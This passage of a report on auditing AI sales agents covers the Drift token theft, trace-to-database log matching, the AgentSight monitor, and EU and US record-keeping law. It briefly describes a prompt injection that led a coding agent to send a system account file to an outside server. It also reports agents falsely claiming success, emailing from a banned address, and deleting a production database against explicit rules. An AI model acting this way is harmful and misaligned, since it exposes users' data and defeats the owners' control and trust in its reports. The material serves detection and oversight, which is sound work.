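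### Why Drift's conversations held no evidence

When Drift looks up a visitor in Salesforce, its software sends a query with the token, and a trace can record both the query and the result. The attackers sent their queries straight to Salesforce from other computers. They needed no conversation, model call or tool call, so even a trace with every field from the BMW example would not have recorded the theft.

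Salesforce's logs recorded the attackers' queries under the account Drift used. An investigator looking only at account names would have seen Drift reading customer data, which was part of its job. But the attackers' queries came from different internet addresses and were sent by different software. According to Clari/Salesloft, genuine Drift traffic comes only from a known list of addresses.

Cloudflare (2025), an internet security company that used Drift on its website, published the most detailed timeline from an affected firm:

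| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August, 22:14 | Attacker logs in with Drift's credential and lists the types of data available |
| 13 August, 19:33 | Attacker runs a broad query on support cases |
| 14 August | Attacker counts accounts, contacts and users, and checks the limits on queries |
| 16 August, 19:28 | Attacker counts the support cases |
| 17 August, 11:11 | Attacker exports the text of the cases in just over three minutes |
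| 17 August, 11:15 | Attacker deletes the export job |
| 20 August | Salesloft cancels the tokens and posts a notice |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| 2 September | Cloudflare notifies its customers |

Cloudflare learned of the breach eleven days after the first login and six days after the export. Its customers learned of it ten days after Cloudflare did. The stolen text included 104 of Cloudflare's own access tokens. Cloudflare found no suspicious use of them but still replaced them.

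The export took three minutes, too little time for anyone to read an alert and stop it. But the first login came four and a half days earlier, from an IP address that Salesloft lists as malicious. Cloudflare and the FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) recommend restricting such connections to approved addresses. A rule that accepted Drift's token only from Drift's addresses would have refused this login. But it might not have stopped the attackers completely, because they had been inside Drift's cloud systems and could perhaps have sent queries from there.

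Limiting what the token could read would have helped even then. Sophos (2025), another security company, used Drift without connecting it directly to Salesforce, so its customers' data was at much less risk. Cloudflare used the chatbot to let website visitors contact the company, which does not seem to require access to the text of all its support cases.

### Which records the affected firms had

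The evidence available to a firm depended partly on what it paid for. The table combines Salesforce's *An Architect’s Guide to Event Monitoring* with other Salesforce documentation:

| Salesforce record | Contents | Kept for | Extra charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login history | Login attempts | 6 months | No |
| Setup audit trail | Changes to settings | 6 months | No |
| Basic event logs | Seven types of event, including logins and total API use | 1 day | No, in the larger editions |
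| Full event logs | Over 70 types, including API calls and report exports | 30 days by default at the time | Yes |
| Stored real-time events | About 20 types, including unusual API activity | Mostly 6 months | Yes |

The attackers ran their queries through Salesforce's API, the interface other programs use to send it requests. A firm with only the free records could look for a strange login but might not be able to tell what the attackers had copied.

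Salesforce produces each daily log the day after the events it records. It keeps the basic log for one day, so the one for 17 August would normally have disappeared by the 19th, a day before Salesloft's first notice. The full log for 8 August, when the thefts began, would have lasted until about 8 September, so a firm notified on 23 August, as Cloudflare was, had about 16 days to save it.

Salesforce now keeps the paid logs for one year by default, although its *Using Event Monitoring* still gave 30 days in July 2026. It is unclear how many of the 700 organisations had these logs in August 2025. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, told firms to check them "if enabled". Firms without them could still ask Salesforce's support staff for the attackers' queries, as Larsen and colleagues recommended.

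The attackers deleted their query jobs but left the logs intact, and Cloudflare used the logs to reconstruct the attack. Salesforce users cannot edit log entries, but they can delete whole log files. Salesforce also warns that outages and moves between servers can leave gaps in the logs. A firm should therefore copy the logs to separate storage that the agent's credentials do not give access to.

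Even the paid logs are delayed, usually by three to six hours for hourly files and by at least a day for daily files. At Cloudflare, the attackers ran their broad query on 13 August, 21 hours after their first login, so the hourly file recording that login would probably have arrived before the query. Salesforce also sells real-time rules that can block some actions, such as exporting a report with more than 2,000 sales leads. The attackers exported Cloudflare's data through a bulk interface instead of a report, so a firm would need to check that its rule covers both.

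In its first notice, Salesloft asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but, as Krebs on Security (2025) points out, did not mention that anyone had stolen tokens, so customers had little reason to check any of these logs. Six days later, Google published a warning that listed the addresses and program names to search for.

### Comparing the agent's trace with the database log

Each agent needs its own account in every system it uses, with access only to the data its job requires. If Drift had shared an account with an accounting program, investigators would have had to separate the two programs' queries before looking for the attackers' queries. A separate account also lets the firm cut off one agent without stopping anything else.

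Giving the agent a separate account does not reveal a stolen token, because the thief's actions appear under the agent's name. To find the thief's actions, the firm can compare the tool calls in the agent's trace with the queries in the database's log. The agent's software gives each tool call a unique request number, records it in the trace and sends it with the query, and the database records the same number in its log.

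Suppose the furniture firm's agent makes four tool calls in ten minutes, numbered 701 to 704. The database log lists five actions under the agent's account:

| Time | Database action | Records affected | Request number | Tool call in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Read customer's account | 1 | 701 | Look up customer |
| 10:03 | Read earlier order | 1 | 702 | Look up orders |
| 10:04 | Save offer | 1 | 703 | Record offer |
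| 10:07 | Export customer list | 48,000 | None | None |
| 10:09 | Change phone number | 1 | 704 | Update contact |

The trace contains no tool call that matches the export at 10:07. A limit on the number of records would also have caught this export, but an attacker could avoid the limit by slowly reading one customer at a time. Each of those reads would look normal in the database log but would still have no matching tool call.

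Besides theft, a mismatch may mean that another program is using the agent's account or that the tracing software lost an entry. If the agent makes 10,000 tool calls a day and the software loses the entries for 0.5% of them, the firm gets 50 harmless mismatches daily. It could immediately investigate unmatched actions that come from an unfamiliar address or affect many records, and check a random sample of the rest. The software should also number each retry separately, or one tool call could produce two database actions with the same number.

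Conversely, if the trace contains "Record offer" but the database has no such action, the agent may have falsely claimed success, as Advani's agents did with refunds.

Some databases cannot store a request number. The firm must then match entries by time, action and customer, which is unreliable when an agent handles many conversations at once. With a rented agent like Drift, the vendor holds the tool-call records and the client holds the database log, so the client needs regular exports from the vendor. Copies exported before a breach are also more valuable than ones requested afterward, because an attacker inside the vendor's systems might alter the traces.

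The two logs will match if an attacker gets the agent itself to make the request. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text that the agent reads, and the agent follows them. A customer might use one to make the furniture agent look up another customer's address, and the trace would contain the matching tool call. Limiting the action itself is a better defence than comparing logs. In August 2025, Salesforce announced in its *Security Advisories* that several standard Agentforce actions, including cancelling an order and updating a contact, would require confirmation to reduce this risk.

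### AgentSight

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) built AgentSight, a research tool that tries to detect prompt injections by comparing what an agent was asked to do with what its computer did. They designed it mainly for coding agents, since these can run almost any command. Ordinary tracing might record that an agent successfully ran a script but not that the script opened a password file, while a system monitor would record the opened file but not the agent's task.

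AgentSight collects both kinds of record without changes to the agent's code. It uses eBPF, which runs small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel, the part of an operating system that controls files, programs and network connections. One probe copies the agent's messages to and from the language model while they are unencrypted. Another records the programs the agent starts, the files it opens and the connections it makes.

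The software then links each action to a model response using three clues:

- the agent, or a program it started, carried out the action;
- the action came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the response;
- a file name, web address or command from the response appears in the action.

A second language model reads the combined record, explains anything suspicious and gives a confidence score. An action can closely follow a response and mention the same file without that response having caused it, so Zheng and colleagues overstate their case when they write that the clues "definitively establish" cause.

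They measured the extra running time on three coding tasks, with three runs each way:

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code collection | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling code | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The average increase is 2.9%, which supports the claim of under 3% only as an average. A language model's response time can easily vary by a second between runs, so three runs are too few to measure such a small increase precisely.

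In the most relevant case study, an agent was told to download and build a program. The program's documentation led to a web page with a hidden instruction, and the agent sent a system file of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and condensed them to 37, and the second model identified the attack. In another test, AgentSight detected an agent repeating the same failed web search. A third test, with six coding agents, showed delays when several agents needed the same files.

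These cases show that the method can work, but they don't provide a detection rate. The evaluation also doesn't include a false alarm rate for ordinary work, which would matter most to a firm with hundreds of thousands of conversations.

AgentSight has to run on the same machine as the agent. A firm that rents an agent such as Drift cannot install probes on the vendor's servers, so only the vendor could use it. Even on those servers, AgentSight would have missed the attackers' queries in August 2025, because they went from the attackers' computers to Salesforce. It might also have missed the theft of the tokens, because its filter keeps only events from the agent and the programs it starts, and discards those from an intruder's separate program.

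## Laws that require records and laws that limit them

Some laws set a minimum period for keeping records, others limit what a firm may collect and store, and one sales conversation can fall under both. In the Drift breach, firms with only one day of Salesforce's basic logs could not tell what the attackers had copied. Keeping logs for longer would have helped them, but European law does not let a firm keep customers' conversations indefinitely in case they prove useful.

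### When the EU's AI Act requires logs

The AI Act, an EU regulation from 2024, has special rules for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. *Article 12*, in the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications. They must also support monitoring by the provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, and by the deployer, which uses it. A firm that builds an agent for its own use is both.

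Article 12 lists specific fields only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data. For other high-risk systems, it gives only the purposes that logs must serve, so a log might comply without most of the fields in the BMW trace.

Article 19 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months, and *Article 26* (European Commission) sets the same minimum for deployers. Each duty covers only the logs under that party's control, so a firm that rents an agent should specify in the contract who holds which records. Both minimums apply unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

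The furniture firm's agent would normally fall outside these rules. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses such as hiring, education and access to essential services, and quoting a price for chairs is not on the list.

Suppose the firm then lets private customers pay in instalments, and its agent asks about their income and debts and decides who qualifies. This agent would probably be high-risk. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, quotes Annex III as covering AI "intended to be used to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons", and reports that the Commission's draft guidelines define creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to pay. An agent that assesses only companies would fall outside this category.

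An agent that only collects the answers and sends them to a bank is harder to classify. William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* describes an exemption for AI that performs a narrow procedural task, which might cover passing on a form. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, so it would not help an agent that scores applicants. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May, and the final version may treat these cases differently.

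None of these logging duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them, citing delays in technical standards and national enforcement bodies. They now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, including credit assessment, as National Law Review reports, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as machinery.

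The Act's grace period gives some systems more time. A system already on the market before the cutoff date stays exempt until its design changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the amendment clarifies the scope of this grace period. Firms often replace the models in sales agents, and whether a new model counts as a significant change is debatable. A firm that wants to argue that it doesn't would need a dated history of its configuration versions.

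### Telling customers that they are dealing with AI

Article 50 of the AI Act imposes a separate duty that covers ordinary sales agents. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI no later than the first interaction. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, confirms that the postponement does not affect it.

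There is an exception where the use of AI is obvious, but Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* describes it as limited. The BMW Toronto customer thought Quinn was a person, which suggests that relying on the exception would be risky for a sales firm.

The firm should record the wording of the AI disclosure notice that the customer received and when it was delivered. An instruction to the model to introduce itself as AI proves only that the firm asked for a notice. If ordinary software inserts the notice instead, the same record covers every conversation under that configuration version.

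### What data protection law limits

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 2018. It covers information about an identifiable person, which includes most of what a consumer writes to a sales agent. A firm needs a specific purpose and a legal basis for each use of that information. It may collect only what the purpose requires and keep it only as long as the purpose lasts.

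A firm that stores all its full traces "for observability" has not explained why it needs them, because that term covers purposes that need different records. Settling disputes may justify keeping an offer for years. Measuring how often the agent makes mistakes needs only a random sample, and training an automated reviewer may work just as well with names and addresses removed.

Customers can ask for a copy of their data, and the firm normally has one month to answer. The copy may have to include what the model wrote about the customer. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Nowak* that an examiner's comments on an exam paper are personal data about the candidate. By the same reasoning, a trace line such as "seems anxious, unlikely to compare prices" is probably personal data about the customer.

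Customers can also ask the firm to delete their data. The firm may refuse to delete data it needs to meet a legal obligation or to bring or defend a legal claim, but a dispute over one price does not justify keeping the whole conversation.

The Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the changes were still under negotiation after the AI Act amendment took effect, so firms should plan around the existing GDPR text.

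### One conversation, item by item

Suppose a woman in Lyon asks a furniture shop's agent for a standing desk because she has a slipped disc. She gives her name and address and, without being asked, types her card number into the chat. The agent offers a €600 desk for €540 under a current promotion. She accepts and declines the newsletter.

| Item in the trace | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
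| Notice that she is dealing with AI | Keep | Evidence for Article 50 |
| "Because of a slipped disc" | Mask as "health reason" | Health data has extra protection, and the order needs only the desk's height |
| Card number | Mask before storage | The payment system handles it |
| Name and address | Separate | The trace needs only a customer number |
| Price-list result, promotion rule, guardrail result | Keep | Shows why the price was €540 |
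| Offer as delivered, and her acceptance | Keep | Evidence of the agreed terms |
| Model's written reasoning | Delete after 90 days | Useful for finding faults, but contains guesses about her |
| Remaining conversation | Delete after 90 days, unless there is a dispute | The order no longer depends on it |
| Refusal of the newsletter | Keep, apart from the trace | The shop has to respect it |

The 90-day dispute period is an illustration from the BMW example, not a legal limit. The shop might keep the offer record much longer, because EU consumers have at least two years to claim for faulty goods.

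Masking has to happen before the software writes the trace, since a card number removed later may survive in a backup or in a vendor's copy. Software can recognise most card numbers by their format, but people describe illnesses in many ways, so some health data will get through. Masking can also destroy evidence. If the agent had offered the discount because she mentioned her back, the masked trace should still show that a health reason came just before the offer.

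Replacing the customer's name in the trace with a number limits the harm from a leak, but the trace is still personal data as long as the shop can look up the number. The number also makes requests easier to answer: if she asks for deletion after a month, the shop can find all her traces, delete the reasoning and small talk, and keep the offer and invoice. The shop would also have to search the labelled conversations it uses to test its automated reviewer.

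### Lawsuits over recorded calls and chats

California's 1967 wiretap law forbids outsiders to read or learn the contents of a communication in transit unless all participants consent. Customers can claim $5,000 per violation without proving a loss, so 10,000 calls could lead to a claim for $50 million. A firm does not wiretap its own conversations, but its AI vendor may count as an outsider.

In *Ambriz v. Google*, callers to companies including Verizon and Hulu sued Google over its contact-centre software, which transcribed calls and suggested replies to staff. Google argued that it was only a tool those companies used, like a tape recorder, and that its terms barred it from using the calls for its own purposes without their permission. The callers replied that Google was a separate listener because it was capable of using what it heard.

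A federal judge in California sided with the callers in February 2025 and let the case continue. The judge relied on a "capability" test from an earlier case, *Javier v. Assurance IQ*. The argument for the test is that the law bans reading intercepted words separately from using them, so a customer should not have to prove use to complain about reading. Critics could object that the test exposes a vendor to liability for something it has promised not to do and may never have done.

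*Taylor v. ConverseNow* concerned a sales agent, an AI system that took a customer's phone order for Domino's. The customer alleged that the vendor used such calls to improve its own products. In August 2025 a judge of the same court let her wiretap claim go ahead too.

In *Gutierrez v. Converse*, however, the shoe company won. A shopper had sued over its website chat, which ran on Salesforce's software. In July 2025 a federal appeals court upheld judgment for Converse because she had no evidence that Salesforce had read her messages or tried to read them in transit. The decision is unpublished and does not bind later courts.

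The *Ambriz* and *Taylor* rulings came early in their cases, when judges assume the customer's allegations are true. Neither ruling found that a vendor broke the law. Cases like these often settle, so a firm should check the court's docket before relying on either ruling.

Under either approach, a vendor that can read a client's traces and train its own models on them is in a weaker legal position than one that stores them encrypted under the client's key. The GDPR also restricts such training, because a vendor that processes data for a client may normally do so only on the client's instructions. Notice is safest when it comes before the first message and mentions both the recording and the vendor, since consent given afterwards may not count.

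### Records of consent to automated calls

In February 2024 the U.S. Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. Under the FCC's rules, a sales call with such a voice needs the person's prior written consent, and a recording of the call cannot prove that the firm had it. Damages are $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate.

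For each person it calls, a firm should be able to produce:

- the form as the person saw it, including the seller's name and the mention of artificial voices;
- the statement that consent is not a condition of buying anything;
- the phone number, the signature (which can be electronic) and the date;
- any later withdrawal, with its date and wording.

A "consent: yes" field in a database proves none of this. The federal Telemarketing Sales Rule, where it applies, also requires sellers to keep consent records and call details for five years.

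People can withdraw consent in any reasonable way, including by telling the agent during a call, and the firm has at most ten business days to comply. The agent's software therefore has to pass a request like "don't call me again" to every system that makes calls. A single shared list of these requests avoids the problem SaaStr had with its duplicated suppression rule.

In 2025 the Supreme Court ruled in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* that trial courts do not have to follow the FCC's reading of the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. Some courts may therefore accept spoken consent, but a firm with written consent does not have to argue that spoken consent is enough.

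### The FTC chairman on agents and audit trails

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools", according to *FTC chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct of agents*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. He said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that companies had sometimes described AI systems as beyond human control, but that audit trails later showed the systems had followed their instructions.

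His remarks followed a series of incidents in which agents under test got into other organisations' systems. Reuters took him to mean that the developers who instruct agents should be liable. A sales firm also writes instructions for its agent, so the same reasoning could apply to the firm.

His example applies to an agent that followed its rules, but SaaStr's 10K sent its email from an address its stored rules banned. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a similar case at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. A coding agent with explicit safety rules found an access token in an unrelated file and deleted the production database in about nine seconds. It broke its rules but stayed within the access the token gave it. A log of permissions would show that the company had left the token within reach, while a log of instructions alone would make the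 agent seem solely at fault.

No rule, statute or court decision backs Ferguson's remarks on audit trails, as Brinsa points out. An opinion piece by Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC* therefore goes too far in arguing that Ferguson's emphasis on them creates "a de facto federal standard", under which companies would need unalterable logs of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. Ferguson has also taken a narrow view of developers' liability before. In 2024 he dissented from an FTC case against Rytr, an AI writing service, because he did not think a provider was liable merely for offering a product that customers could use to deceive.

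Ferguson also said the FTC would study personalised pricing, meaning prices based on an individual's data, by asking consumer-facing companies for information. The study would not create a new rule. The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable* quotes him as wanting to know whether merchants use such data to charge people different prices. A firm whose agent negotiates prices could answer only if its log linked each price to the data used to set it.

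### Where the duties fit together and where they conflict

For an ordinary sales agent, a firm can satisfy most of these laws by keeping a short record of each offer for years and the full trace for only weeks. Most of the unnecessary personal data is in the full trace, so the firm deletes that data early. In one opening message, the agent can tell the customer that it is an AI, that the firm records the conversation, and which vendor processes the conversation.

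Deletion requests are harder to meet when nobody can alter the log. If the furniture shop adds every conversation to a permanent log, it cannot delete the Lyon customer's messages when she asks. It could encrypt each customer's text under a separate key and destroy that key on request, which makes the text unreadable but leaves the sequence of entries intact. Regulators may not accept this as deletion in every case, so it is safer to store personal text elsewhere and keep only a reference to it in the permanent log.

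An opt-out creates a smaller conflict, because the firm has to remember whom not to contact. If it deletes all its data on a customer and then buys a marketing list that includes her address, the agent will write to her again. The firm can keep her address or number on a suppression list that it uses only to avoid contacting her.

Deletion can also bias an audit, since customers who had a bad experience may be more likely to ask for their records to be deleted. Before deleting a sampled conversation, the firm can add its result to a total, such as 12 wrong discounts in 2,000 conversations under one configuration version. The total doesn't identify anyone, but the firm can't reread the deleted conversations if it later changes its definition of a wrong discount.

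The instalment agent will face the most direct conflict from December 2027. If an applicant asks for deletion after two months, the firm can refuse to delete the logs that the AI Act makes it keep for six months, because the GDPR allows an exception for legal obligations. That exception does not cover other data the firm chose to record. The firm therefore has to mark each field in the agent's logs as legally required or not before the first applicant writes.
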